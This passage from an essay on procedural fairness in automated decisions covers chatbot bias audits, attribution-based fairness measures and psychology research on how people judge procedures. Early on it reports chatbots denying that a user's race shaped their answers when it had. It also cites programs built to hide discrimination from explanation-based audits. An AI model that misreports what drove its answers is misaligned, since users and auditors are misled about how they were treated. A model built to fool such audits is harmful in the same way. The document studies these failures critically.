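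The researchers then asked each chatbot whether the user's race had influenced its recommendations. When GPT-4o answered yes to Black users, the neighbourhoods it had recommended were 35.6% Black on average. When it did not acknowledge an influence, they were 15.9% Black, compared with 12.5% for users who had revealed nothing. So GPT-4o acknowledged the larger influences but not the smaller ones. When users had only hinted at their race, the chatbots acknowledged an influence at most 7.7% of the time.

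A chatbot answers such a question from the text of the conversation, without inspecting the calculation behind its earlier answer. A false denial misleads a user who has asked directly, even if it is not a lie. Rubel and colleagues' argument that people have a claim to understand their own situation applies more strongly here than in the tenant's case, because choosing a university or a home affects a significant part of someone's life.

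It is less clear whether the recommendations left users worse off. A Black student may be glad to hear about historically Black colleges. But the neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B suggested to users who said they were Black contained only 7.8% of the three cities' Black residents. Someone who relied on that list would have missed the neighbourhoods where most Black residents live, and many others that might have suited her.

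Chatbots can now carry an inference about a user from one conversation into the next. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* tested ChatGPT's memory with invented users who expressed typical Republican or Democratic views on abortion, gun rights, vaccination and diversity programmes. In new conversations about other subjects, answers to the Republican user mentioned "economy" and "local" more often, while answers to the Democratic user mentioned "democracy" and "global" more often. Users would have struggled to predict what ChatGPT would save. It saved the Democratic user's support for gun control after one message, but saved nothing after the Republican user sent 11 messages supporting gun rights. The researchers asked only eight questions and used the 4o version of ChatGPT, so the study shows how such an influence can persist, but not how common it is. Newer chatbots may also behave differently,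 given how much the résumé results changed between generations.

### From a changed answer to a wrong

In each of these experiments, the researchers changed a trait, or a sign of it, and the output changed. This does not establish whether anyone was wronged. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean only a systematic shift in decisions, and leave it to others to judge whether a particular shift is unfair. Gao and colleagues, however, write that a screener that favours any group fails "the basic requirement of equal treatment". That is a moral premise, which their data neither support nor undermine. A defender of the harm-based account would want to know how well the people hired did their jobs and what happened to those who were rejected.

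When a man loses to a woman with the same record, the hiring results are direct evidence of how her sex disadvantaged him. No experiment could establish the woman's complaint in this way, because her complaint does not depend on the outcome she received.

Cha (2026) argues in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* that auditors cannot recognize every harm by examining a chatbot's outputs. Two users from the same group may react to the same answer in opposite ways. A user may also change her mind, for example if she first enjoys getting recipes from her own culture and later finds them reductive. Cha focuses on harms that people can identify and report, and proposes that developers let users and communities say what harms them while using a system.

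This would help with answers that users can see are crude or insulting, but not with the tenant's letter. The letter is useful, and she has no idea that the chatbot guessed where she grew up, so someone would have to tell her about the guess before finding out whether she minds.

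## How to test a decision process apart from its results

The candidate did not get a bad result, so evidence for her complaint has to come from how the screener works. An auditor can change one trait on her résumé and see whether the score changes, but this method covers one applicant at a time and measures only outputs. Since about 2018, computer scientists have also tried to measure whether a program assesses different groups the same way. They first examined which inputs a program receives, and more recently have compared how much each input contributes to the decisions.

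### Asking people which inputs are fair

Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, proposed that developers ask people which inputs are fair to use and drop the others. They define a program's process fairness as the share of people who accept every one of its inputs:

process fairness(*F*) = |⋂ *U*_f| / |*U*|,

where *F* is the set of inputs, *U* is everyone in the survey, and *U*_f is the people who think it fair to use input *f*. Suppose that eight people out of ten accept the use of criminal records and eight accept the use of age. If the same two people object to both, the score is 80%. If four different people object, it is 60%. Adding an input can never raise the score, but it tends to lower it less when the program already has many inputs, because some of the people who object to the new one had already objected to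 another. This regularity let the researchers search quickly for sets of inputs that were both acceptable and useful for prediction.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues surveyed American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and collected 200 judgements on each input. The inputs were for two tasks: predicting reoffending with the COMPAS data, and predicting whether someone stopped by the New York police was carrying an illegal weapon. Workers said whether each input was fair to use, whether it was fair if it made predictions more accurate, and whether it was fair if it made one group more likely to be wrongly labelled high risk. The researchers asked about these effects because they think people are good at judging whether an input is relevant, reliable, private or a matter of choice, but bad at predicting what using it will do. Two of their three measures therefore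 depend partly on results. On both datasets, using the sets of inputs that people found fair also led to reasonably equal outcomes, but made predictions somewhat less accurate.

*Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation of U.S. Recidivism* (2025) reports a more recent survey about tools that predict reoffending. While 91.5% of participants would let such a tool use criminal history, only 35.5% would let it use age, 17.5% sex and 6.0% race. A developer who followed the majority would leave out sex, and the resulting score would overstate women's risk. Majorities can also hide a lot of dissent. Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, found considerable disagreement about which inputs are fair.

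*Automating Procedurally Fair Feature Selection in Machine Learning* (Belitz, Jiang and Bosch, 2021) automates the choice of inputs. Its method uses an "unfairness weight" to set how much unfairness counts against accuracy, so somebody still has to decide how much accuracy to give up.

A bigger problem for the candidate is that a list of inputs does not show how a program uses them. Most people would probably let an employer see applicants' first names and treat being captain of a rowing team as evidence of leadership. The screener could then score high on process fairness even though it uses both to infer the candidate's sex.

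*FairMask* (Peng, Chakraborty and Menzies, 2021) shows how much these two ideas of a fair process can differ. The paper suggests that a system can demonstrate procedural justice by never asking users for protected attributes. Its program still needs a value for sex, so it predicts one from the person's other data. In the Adult income data, high capital gains and long working hours both point towards "male", so the program may enter a woman with that record as a man. This is meant to reduce bias, and Peng and colleagues report smaller gaps between groups without a loss of performance. But anyone who objects to a program silently guessing her sex has the same objection here, even though the program never asks her for it.

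### Comparing explanations for similar people

To find out how a program uses its inputs, researchers compare feature attributions. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, use a measure called GPF_FAE, which also produced the procedural scores for the Adult and COMPAS models described at the start. The calculation has four steps:

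1. Find 100 pairs of people who belong to different groups but are otherwise as similar as possible.
2. Calculate feature attributions for everyone in these pairs. The researchers use SHAP, a method that reveals a person's inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the output.
3. Measure how different the two groups' attributions are.
4. Shuffle the group labels many times. The score is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one.

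In symbols,

GPF_FAE = *d*(*E*₁, *E*₂), where *E*₁ = {*g*(*f*, *x*₁⁽ⁱ⁾)} and *E*₂ = {*g*(*f*, *x*₂⁽ⁱ⁾)}.

Here *f* is the program, *x*₁⁽ⁱ⁾ and *x*₂⁽ⁱ⁾ are the two people in pair *i*, *g* calculates a person's attributions, and *d* stands for steps 3 and 4. The difference in step 3 is the maximum mean discrepancy. It uses a function *k* that is close to 1 for two nearly identical sets of attributions and close to 0 for two very different ones:

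MMD² = (average *k* within *E*₁) + (average *k* within *E*₂) − 2 · (average *k* between *E*₁ and *E*₂).

If people resemble members of the other group as much as members of their own, the terms cancel out. The final score is a *p*-value. When it is close to 1, the program's attributions for the two groups are as alike as the matched people are. When it is 0.05 or below, the difference between the attributions is too large to put down to chance.

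A *p*-value reflects how confidently an auditor can tell the groups apart, not how far apart they are. A modest bonus for every woman can produce a *p*-value near zero, while a bonus large enough to decide the outcome for one woman in a hundred might leave it high. The auditor would still have to examine a candidate's own attributions to learn how the system treated her.

Wang and colleagues also use the idea to train programs. They cannot train on the *p*-value itself, because it does not change smoothly as the program changes, and SHAP is too slow to run at every step. Instead, they pair everyone in the training data with the most similar person from the other group, calculate attributions with a faster method based on gradients, and minimize

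*L* = *L*_CE + α · (1/*k*) Σ ‖*e*₁⁽ⁱ⁾ − *e*₂⁽ⁱ⁾‖₁.

*L*_CE is the usual penalty for wrong predictions, *k* is now the number of pairs, and the sum adds up the differences between the attributions *e*₁ and *e*₂ in each pair. The weight α, which they set to 0.5, determines how much these differences matter.

The tests of the method used seven datasets, including LSAT, which covers law students, and one generated for the study. The table shows results for training with and without the penalty.

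| Data | Procedural score | Gap between groups in positive predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.013 → 0.747 | 0.180 → 0.154 | 85.1% → 84.0% |
| COMPAS | 0.619 → 0.982 | 0.239 → 0.261 | 68.1% → 68.3% |
| LSAT | 0.422 → 0.808 | 0.201 → 0.063 | 89.9% → 89.5% |
| Generated | 0.049 → 1.000 | 0.336 → 0.222 | 88.6% → 87.2% |
| Average of all seven | 0.158 → 0.917 | 0.191 → 0.122 | 84.4% → 83.5% |

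The penalty roughly doubled the training time, to an average of 8.6 seconds. The gap in outcomes usually shrank as well, but on COMPAS it grew slightly.

After this training, the protected attribute had almost no influence on the programs' decisions. The penalty can do more than hiding the attribute from the program, because it covers every input. If an employer retrained the screener this way, many of the pairs would be a woman and a man with similar records but different names and teams. The penalty would then tend to reduce the credit the program gives for a name or team, even if the program had no field for sex. But the employer would have to know the sex of the people in its training data to pair them.

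### Switching the group and keeping the explanation

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, apply a similar test to each individual. They focus mainly on pairs of people who get the same decision for different reasons. For example, a lender's program might approve one applicant mainly for her credit score and income, and approve a financially similar applicant from another group mainly for his employment history and collateral.

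Switching only a person's recorded race could create unrealistic applicants, so Popoola and Sheppard compare each person with a real member of the other group who had the same true outcome, such as repaying a loan, and the most similar finances. They calculate attributions with integrated gradients, which start from a reference person *b* and move in a straight line to the applicant *x*, adding up the effect of each input *j* along the way:

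IG_j(*x*; *b*) = (*x*_j − *b*_j) ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*b* + *t*(*x* − *b*))/∂*x*_j d*t*.

Both people in a pair need to be compared with the same reference person. Suppose one applicant earns $60,000 and belongs to a group with an average income of $50,000, while the other earns $62,000 and belongs to a group with an average of $55,000. If the program gives everyone equal credit for each dollar, and we measure each applicant from their own group's average, the attributions are in the ratio 10 to 7. The program then appears to give less weight to the second applicant's income. If we measure both from $50,000, the ratio is 10 to 12, which reflects only the difference in their incomes.

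The researchers scale each person's attributions to the same overall length and take half the distance between those of two matched people. The result is 0 if the inputs contribute in the same proportions and 1 if they contribute in opposite ways. During training, they penalize this distance along with wrong predictions and unequal error rates. The table shows how many people got the same decision as their match but with different attributions. The middle column shows the results for a standard method of equalizing error rates.

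| Data | Ordinary training | Training for equal error rates | Training with the explanation penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 67.9% | 89.9% | 17.1% |
| Adult | 67.8% | 93.4% | 1.0% |
| US mortgages, 2024 | 50.7% | 50.8% | 1.0% |
| Generated data | 38.9% | 98.5% | 30.0% |

These percentages depend on how large a difference in attributions counts as a different reason. Even so, equalizing error rates did not make the explanations more alike, and on three of the four datasets it made them less alike.

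Popoola and Sheppard go further and suggest that procedural fairness may be the more fundamental goal, because fair outcomes follow from it. They cite a result on German Credit, where the explanation penalty alone reduced the gap in error rates to exactly zero. But the penalty may have done this by producing a program that approves every applicant, which would also have no gap. Since 70% of applicants in this dataset are good risks, approving everyone would give an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 2 × 0.7 × 1 / (0.7 + 1) = 0.8235. This matches the score they report to four decimal places.

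*Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), by the same researchers, explains each person's result twice, first by comparison with the average member of one group who had the same true outcome, then by comparison with the average such member of the other group. Penalizing the difference between the two explanations reduced it by about two-thirds or more on each of four datasets, and predictions stayed about as good. On COMPAS, several methods had identical gaps in error rates (0.023), but their explanation differences ranged from 0.034 to 0.193. Across 140 trained models, the gap in error rates accounted for only about 6% of the variation in explanation differences.

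This supports the claim that outcome tests miss differences in procedure, but the income example shows a flaw in the measure. The applicant who earns $60,000 is $10,000 above one group's average and $5,000 above the other's. A program that applies one formula to everyone can get a poor score just because the groups have different average incomes. To improve the score, training has to reduce the program's reliance on income, which might make lending more equal without making the rule more consistent.

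### One pass mark and two rules

Suppose eight people take an exam with a pass mark of 60. Their recorded scores are 50, 60, 70 and 80 in group A, and 40, 50, 60 and 70 in group B.

| Rule | Passes in group A | Passes in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Same rule for everyone | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 10 points added for group B | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Under the second rule, the groups pass at the same rate, so the program satisfies demographic parity. But it no longer treats people with the same recorded score alike. If someone in A and someone in B both score 50, each gets 50 points for the exam, and the person in B gets another 10 for group membership. A test that compares attributions would show this difference of 10, and the same difference for the pairs who scored 60 and 70.

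Only the person in B who scored 50 has a different result. The people in B who scored 60 and 70 would have passed anyway, and the one who scored 40 still fails. The person who scored 50 now passes, while the person in A with the same score fails, so group membership decided the result, as it did for the job candidate.

Now suppose the examiners mistakenly recorded all of group B's scores 10 points too low, so the true scores are 50, 60, 70 and 80 in both groups. The rule that seemed consistent is now unfair, because it fails someone in B who really scored 60 and passes someone in A who did the same. Adding 10 points to B's scores corrects the mistake, so the rule that does this is now the fair one.

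The test would not show this, even if the auditor knew about the mistake and matched people by their true scores. For someone in A with a true score of 60, the attributions are 60 for the exam and 0 for the group. For someone in B with the same true score, they are 50 and 10. The totals are equal, but each attribution differs by 10, so the corrected program looks even less consistent than before. If the examiners corrected the records before entering them, the program could make exactly the same decisions by applying one rule to everybody, and it would get a perfect procedural score.

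An auditor therefore needs to know what the recorded scores mean before interpreting the test. The auditor cannot tell from the pass rates or the attributions whether the scores are too low. To find out, the examiners would have to mark the papers again or see how people do later. If they had under-marked only some of group B, a flat 10 points would correct those people's scores but give the rest of the group an unearned advantage. For the screener, nobody has shown that women's records understate their abilities, so the employer cannot defend the extra credit as a correction.

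### When biased data and an unfair process cancel out

Wang and colleagues found the same pattern as in the exam when they varied the procedure of real models. They trained simple linear models on data that favoured one group, then set the weight on the protected attribute by hand. With a weight of zero, the models had procedural scores at or near 1, but the data still produced a gap in outcomes. The gap widened when they gave extra weight to the advantaged group. As they increasingly favoured the disadvantaged group, the gap narrowed, almost disappeared and then reopened in the other direction, while the procedural score kept falling.

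Standard methods for equalizing outcomes can do this without anyone intending it. Wang and colleagues tried three methods for reducing the gap in positive predictions during training. All three narrowed the gap, but most of the programs' procedural scores stayed close to zero. On COMPAS and LSAT, where the process had been relatively fair, it became unfair. The attributions showed that the programs had begun to favour the disadvantaged group. The screener's preference for women could have arisen the same way. If an employer asks a developer to equalize interview rates, the developer may deliver a program that gives women extra credit, even though neither chose that rule.

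The researchers also compared the effects of the data and the process. With clean data and a fair process, the gap in outcomes was at most 0.053. With biased data and a fair process, it ranged from 0.004 to 0.261. With nearly or completely clean data and an unfair process, it ranged from 0.124 to 0.466. They conclude that the process has more influence than the data. But they created the unfair programs by rewarding differences in attributions during training, and they chose the size of the reward. A smaller reward might have led to smaller gaps, so the comparison does not show which problem is worse in practice.

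They recommend removing bias from the data before training a procedurally fair program. For most of their datasets, they did this by removing all information related to the protected attribute. In the exam example, this would eliminate the 10-point difference whether the examiners had made a mistake or group B had really done worse.

### A design based on Rawls

In *Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2023) try to build a fair process instead of testing a finished one. They borrow two requirements from Rawls: people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, and any inequalities should benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. Rawls proposed these principles for the main institutions of a society, and Tang and colleagues treat an automated decision as a small-scale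 version of such an institution.

They object that causal rules such as path-specific fairness can create new unfairness while removing the old. Training can block the effect of sex along unacceptable paths by changing the weights of features that nobody objected to. In a simulated example, different solutions gave the same acceptable feature different weights, with no obvious reason to prefer one. Applicants' prospects would then depend on which solution the training happened to reach. The alternative works as follows:

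1. Draw a graph of what causes what, and mark the objectionable links.
2. Train the program on all the data without any fairness constraint.
3. When making a prediction, replace each person's real value on an objectionable link with a reference value that is the same for everyone.
4. Choose the reference values that give the least advantaged group the best predictions on average.

In the Adult data, the researchers marked the links from sex to income and from marital status to income as objectionable. The best reference values for women were "female" on the first link and "married" on the second, so the program treats everybody as a married woman on those links. As a result, it predicted a high income for a larger share of women. An existing causal method had instead lowered this share among women with low incomes, where it was already very low.

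This design has an advantage over blindness because the program is given people's sex during training, which reduces the need for other features to stand in for it. In the exam example, everyone's reference value would be "group B", so all eight people would get the extra 10 points. Four people in A and three in B would pass, and people with the same recorded score would get the same result. But a shortlist usually has a fixed number of places. If the exam had only six, adding 10 points to everyone's score would leave the ranking unchanged and help nobody.

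The design also does not separate the process from its results, because step 4 selects the reference values by their results for one group. The data cannot show which links are objectionable, so step 1 depends on a moral judgement.

### Problems with attributions and similarity

Attribution tests are reliable only if the attributions are accurate. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reviews experiments in which researchers built discriminatory programs whose explanations did not reveal the discrimination. Some explanation methods feed a program artificial inputs, and a developer can build the program to detect these inputs and process them without discriminating. The review also cites a proof that a broad class of methods for explaining finished programs cannot reliably distinguish fair programs from unfair ones, and it concludes that such explanations can never certify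 that a process is fair. An auditor can still use them to find grounds for suspicion, but a good score is weak evidence of fairness when the developer knows how the auditor will test.

A similar problem arises when developers use the same attribution method for training and testing, because a program may learn to look consistent only when measured by that method. Popoola and Sheppard used integrated gradients for both and acknowledge that another method might give different results. Wang and colleagues trained with one method and tested with another, SHAP, so their improvements are less likely to be an artefact of the training method.

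To compare similar people, someone also has to decide what makes them similar. Popoola and Sheppard leave this to experts, who should choose financial features that reflect creditworthiness, are legal to use and are not strong proxies for protected attributes. These conditions are hard to apply. For German Credit, Popoola and Sheppard matched people partly by age, which is a protected attribute in American lending law. If a lender matched applicants by years of continuous employment, it would overlook why Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach's single mother has gaps in her career.

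All these methods also need a fixed list of inputs and a single score or decision to explain, whereas the tenant's chatbot takes whatever she types and produces a letter. Auditors can give a chatbot paired prompts and compare the answers, but that again tests outputs. Popoola and Sheppard leave extending explanation penalties to text for future work.

### Consistency and the other rules

Even a perfect test of this kind would cover mainly one of Leventhal's six rules, consistency. A program that gave every applicant with a short surname an extra 10 points could pass because it would treat women and men alike. But it would break the accuracy rule, since surname length is unrelated to someone's ability to do a job.

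In *Do the Ends Justify the Means?*, Morse, Teodorescu and colleagues (2021) relate Leventhal's rules to five common fairness criteria: blindness, demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and accuracy parity, which requires a program to be equally accurate for each group. They find that these criteria mostly concern outcomes, and they advise organizations to choose among them according to the situation. Blindness is an attempt at bias suppression, and accuracy parity addresses part of the accuracy rule, but none of the five criteria covers correctability.

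*Do the Ends Justify the Means?* leaves out voice, people's opportunity to put their concerns to whoever decides. A note explains that voice is closely related to representativeness but falls outside Leventhal's theory. Comparing attributions cannot measure voice. Even if an employer retrained the screener until it gave women and men identical explanations, the candidate would still have no way to find out how it had assessed her, or to tell anyone that it had misread her record.

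## Whether people object to a procedure that favours them

People accept a disappointing result more readily if they think the procedure behind it was fair, which psychologists call the fair process effect. Brockner and Wiesenfeld describe a study of a factory that had frozen pay for a year. Half of the employees in the study attended workshops, where they learned that senior managers had considered their concerns and applied the freeze impartially. Employees' trust in the organization depended on how much hardship the freeze had caused them, but only among those who had not attended.

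The candidate, by contrast, got a good result from a questionable procedure. If people like her would object on learning how the employer chose them, that would give some support to the claim that a system can wrong someone it helps. If they would not mind, defenders of the harm-based account could say that most people share their view.

### Why procedures matter to people

Thibaut and Walker attributed people's concern for procedures to self-interest. A fair procedure makes good results more likely in the long run, so someone who loses today can still expect to do well later. In 1988 Allan Lind and Tom Tyler argued that this was incomplete, and proposed the "group value" theory. People define themselves partly by the groups they belong to, and they treat a group's procedures as a sign of their standing in it. If a manager refuses an employee's request without listening to her first, she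 may conclude that the organization has little respect for her, and her self-esteem may suffer. On this theory, people value fair procedures for their own sake as well as for better results. Cropanzano reviews both explanations and a third, the moral virtues model.

The self-interest explanation predicts that the candidate will mind the screener's use of her sex only if she expects it to hurt her later, perhaps when she applies for an engineering job. The group value theory's prediction is less definite, because on learning what happened she might conclude either that the employer wants more women or that it did not think her record worth reading. But she can't draw either conclusion while the inference stays secret. The theory explains why people care about treatment they notice, so it cannot by itself explain a complaint about treatment they never discover.

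### Winners and losers

Brockner and Wiesenfeld's review covers 45 independent samples from courts, workplaces and laboratories. The fairness of the procedure usually affected people's reactions more when the outcome was bad. When the outcome was good, people reacted fairly well even if the procedure was unfair.

In one study, 99 male students played the president of a company on trial. For some of them, the court appointed a single lawyer to represent both sides. On one nine-point measure, students who won under this arrangement gave an average rating of 8.83, while those who lost gave 1.45. In another study, 102 students did a clerical task, and the experimenter underpaid some of them. Students stole the most money when their pay was unfair and had also been set by an unfair method.

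Four Dutch experiments with 324 students are closer to the candidate's case. In two, students imagined applying for a job they badly wanted. The researchers told them whether they had got it and whether the selection procedure was accurate. In the other two, students took a test, and the researchers told them they had passed or failed. In all four, the accuracy of the procedure mattered more to students who received bad news.

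A flaw in the procedure sometimes seems to please the winners. Lind and Lissak had 120 students play defendants in a simulated trial, in which the judge was sometimes a friend of the opposing lawyer. Defendants who won in front of the biased judge were especially satisfied with the procedure, perhaps because they had won in spite of him. The bias in the candidate's case worked in her favour, as if the judge were a friend of her own lawyer. She did not win in spite of it, so the result does not apply to her.

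The review does not estimate an average effect, because the studies measured reactions too varied to combine. Its main table lists only studies that found a significant interaction between procedure and outcome, and a footnote mentions several that did not. The pattern means that procedure matters less to winners, who may still care about it.

There is one exception to the pattern. When people judged themselves instead of the decision or the decision-maker, outcomes mattered more if the procedure was fair. Brockner, in *High procedural fairness*, notes that far fewer studies have found this. The exception makes sense, because people can take passing a test as evidence of their ability only if the test was fair. A candidate who learned that her sex had put her on the shortlist might stay pleased with the interview but lose some of the confidence it had given her.

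Brockner and Wiesenfeld also suggest that winners are so forgiving because people look for explanations mainly when something bad or unexpected happens to them. A rejected applicant goes over the procedure to find out what went wrong, while an applicant who expected an interview and got one has little reason to think about it. If so, winners may be content because they have not examined the procedure, rather than because they have examined it and approved.

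### Favourable results from biased algorithms

A good result also sways people when an algorithm makes the decision. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where a "Master" qualification gives access to better-paid tasks. They told the workers that a new algorithm would decide who qualified. Some workers saw a table with similar error rates for every group. Others saw very unequal rates, such as 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women. The researchers then randomly assigned each worker to be told that they had passed or failed.

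The analysis covered 579 people, who rated the algorithm's fairness from 1 to 7. Failing lowered the rating by 1.03 points, and unequal error rates lowered it by 0.40. The regression gives the following ratings for someone who had expected to pass:

| Result | Similar error rates | Unequal error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 4.93 | 4.54 |
| Failed | 3.90 | 3.50 |

Workers who passed under a biased algorithm therefore gave it higher fairness ratings than workers who failed gave an unbiased one. Still, bias lowered the ratings overall, so workers were not thinking only about themselves. The regression can't show whether bias mattered less to those who passed, as Brockner and Wiesenfeld's pattern would suggest, because it assumes that bias had the same effect on both groups.

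"Bias" here also means unequal error rates, which describe results. The researchers did not say that the algorithm used anyone's sex or race. They also did not say which groups the errors helped, so a woman who passed could not tell whether the algorithm tended to favour women or hold them back.

Wang, Harper and Zhu also varied how they described the algorithm's development and use, including whether staff reviewed its decisions and whether the organization published details about it. These descriptions had no significant effect on average and together explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings. But unequal error rates lowered ratings more when an outside company had built the algorithm or when the organization was open about how it worked. How much the outcome affected ratings depended on education. People with more than a bachelor's degree gave nearly the same ratings whether they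 passed or failed.

### People who learn that they got more than others

People do not always put their own interests first. Lee and colleagues asked 71 people in 23 groups to divide snacks and drinks that they could take home. Participants said how much they wanted each item, and an algorithm designed for fair division allocated the items. They rated the fairness of the result when they first saw it, again after the researchers had explained the algorithm and shown everyone's preferences, and again after the group had been free to change the allocation.

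The explanations made some people think the result fairer and others think it less fair. Some of those who thought it less fair had received their first choices and assumed that everyone else had too. They lowered their ratings when they saw that they had done better than the others. One man complained that the algorithm had favoured his choices. In interviews, 15 participants described reactions of this kind, though Lee and colleagues warn that such counts do not show how common a reaction is.

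These people objected to a division that favoured them, but mainly for the sake of those who got less. They were complaining about how the outcomes compared. The candidate might feel a similar unease about the man who lost his interview, but their objection does not show that she would feel wronged herself.

Another participant had a worry closer to the candidate's complaint. She thought she had received too many items and wondered whether the other person had given them to her "because I was a woman". His preferences then showed that he had wanted only certain kinds of items, so her suspicion was wrong. Her case shows that a beneficiary can be uneasy about the reason for a favour, and that an explanation can reassure her. An explanation that confirmed her suspicion might have made her more uneasy.

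Control over the result had the most consistent effect. Only 22% of the groups changed the allocation, but every group thought it was fair after having the chance to change it. Some participants had tried alternatives and found none better, while others said talking to the group helped. Because the discussion and the power to change the result came together, and always last, the study cannot separate their effects. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that letting people explore alternatives could create an illusion of fairness.

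### Judging a procedure before knowing the result

One way to keep people's own results from colouring their judgement is not to give them any. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, asked 1,598 Americans about three kinds of government decision: where to send police patrols, which pupils to admit to a school and where to settle refugees. Each participant read about one procedure in all three settings, without learning what it decided in any particular case. The average fairness ratings, again from 1 to 7, were as follows:

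| Who decides | Fairness |
|---|---|
| An official who always makes an independent assessment as well as using the algorithm | 5.20 |
| An official without an algorithm | 4.89 |
| An official who usually relies on the algorithm alone | 4.84 |
| The algorithm alone | 4.64 |

The differences are small. The largest, between the top and bottom rows, has an effect size of *r* = 0.155, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The two middle rows did not differ significantly, and people rated even the algorithm alone above the midpoint of the scale. The gap in points between the best and worst procedures is about half the effect of failing in Wang, Harper and Zhu's experiment, though the questions and the people were different.

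People preferred the official who always checked the algorithm partly because they expected this procedure to be more accurate. But expected accuracy did not explain why they rated the algorithm alone lower than the official alone. They seem to have had some other objection to leaving the decision to a machine, as we would expect from Eggert's argument about moral receptiveness. Participants also gave similar answers about whether they would want a procedure used for decisions about themselves and for decisions about the public.

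This design suits the candidate's complaint better than asking winners how they feel, because the employer owed her proper consideration before anyone knew the result, and the relevant judgement is one she could have made then. However, none of the procedures that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach described used a person's sex without telling them.

### Explanations and appeals

Other researchers have removed the effect of good results by studying only bad ones. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, gave people stories about algorithms that refused a loan, a promotion or cheap car insurance. They chose rejections partly because Brockner and Wiesenfeld had found that people care more about procedure in such cases. Each story came with one of four kinds of explanation, or none:

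- **Input influence:** how much each fact about the person counted for or against her.
- **Sensitivity:** how different a fact would have to be to change the result.
- **Case-based:** a similar person from the data on which the developers trained the algorithm.
- **Demographic:** how often people of the same age, sex or occupation received each result.

In an online experiment, 325 people each saw only one kind of explanation, and the kind made little difference to most fairness ratings. In a second experiment, 65 people saw all four kinds for the same decision and rated the case-based explanations lower, especially compared with the sensitivity ones. So people could tell a less convincing explanation from a better one mostly when they could compare them. A job candidate usually gets at most one explanation, so she would have nothing to compare it with.

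People also did not clearly separate the process from the result. Their ratings of whether the process was fair correlated at 0.69 with their ratings of whether the person deserved the outcome. Binns and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.48 between procedural and distributive justice from an earlier analysis of 45 studies, mostly from organizations.

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) told 267 people about Kim, a fictional customer whose bank had refused a loan application. They varied three safeguards: whether the bank explained the decision, whether an employee checked cases in which the algorithm was unsure, and whether Kim could contest the result. They also varied whether Kim wanted the loan for a house or a holiday.

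The right to contest the decision made people think the procedure was fairer, with a partial eta squared of 0.14, meaning that it accounted for 14% of the variation the other factors left unexplained. Explanations had a larger effect (0.22), but on a separate rating of the information Kim received. The employee's checks had no detectable effect on how fair people thought the procedure was. The researchers had planned a sample large enough to detect medium-sized effects, so they could have missed one as small as those in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's study, although a further analysis suggested there was no effect.

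Even when Kim could appeal, people did not think Kim had much of a voice. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating for voice was −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 if Kim could challenge the decision and add information, and −0.65 if Kim could ask a new person to decide. The bank offered an appeal only after a rejection, and the candidate would have had no use for one because the employer gave her what she asked for.

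### Reactions to the use of race and sex

To know whether the candidate would object, we need to know how people react to the use of her sex, not just to algorithms in general. Wang, Harper and Zhu mention research in which people judged college admissions fairer if the college did not consider gender. But the participants in Binns and colleagues' laboratory study disagreed. One protested that an explanation treated gender as something that "determines how you act". Another accepted a young man being refused cheap insurance, because young men have more accidents. Yurrita and colleagues avoided the issue by leaving gender out of the bank's criteria, because it is a legally protected characteristic.

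In *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning* (2021), Julian Nyarko, Sharad Goel and Roseanna Sommers found that people generally disliked using race and gender to predict which defendants would be dangerous if released before trial. Support rose substantially after people read a short passage explaining that ignoring race and gender can harm the groups it is meant to protect.

A defender of the harm-based account can take this as evidence that people were objecting to effects. A proceduralist can reply that the passage gave people a justification. The result is evidence against the claim that most people regard blindness as an absolute requirement, but it does not show how they would react to a system that used a trait secretly and without a good reason.

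In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2023), Yochanan Bigman and colleagues reported that people felt less outrage at gender discrimination in hiring when an algorithm was responsible, because they were less likely to think it was motivated by prejudice. This fits Slavny and Parr's view that the discriminator's reasons help to make discrimination wrong. It also suggests that the candidate would be less offended by the screener than by a recruiter who liked having young women around the office. But if her complaint is about the employer's negligence, the software's lack of motive is irrelevant, and people who are less outraged because of it may be overlooking someone they ought to blame.

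None of these experiments varied both a person's own result and whether an algorithm had used her sex. To vary both, researchers could ask people to apply for real paid work, tell them at random whether they had got it, and then say that the program had counted their sex in their favour, against them or not at all. They would also need to tell another group that something trivial, such as the length of their covering letter, had tipped the decision. Otherwise, they could not know whether successful women minded the use of their sex or only learning that they had not fully earned the job. The researchers would have to reveal the truth afterwards, as Wang, Harper and Zhu did.

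### Contentment and fairness

If such an experiment found that hardly any successful women objected, how much this would prove would depend on what they knew. A person's satisfaction with something she doesn't know about is no evidence that it was acceptable. Marta was content with the committee's help because she did not know why it had helped her. Someone who doesn't know that her flatmate reads her diary will be content too.

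If a candidate knows all the facts and still does not mind, that is better evidence that the procedure did not wrong her. But her good result may have influenced her judgement, and she may be choosing not to press a valid complaint. A creditor who forgives a debt was still owed the money. A candidate might gladly give up her complaint in return for a job, but that choice was hers to make, and the employer did not offer it to her.

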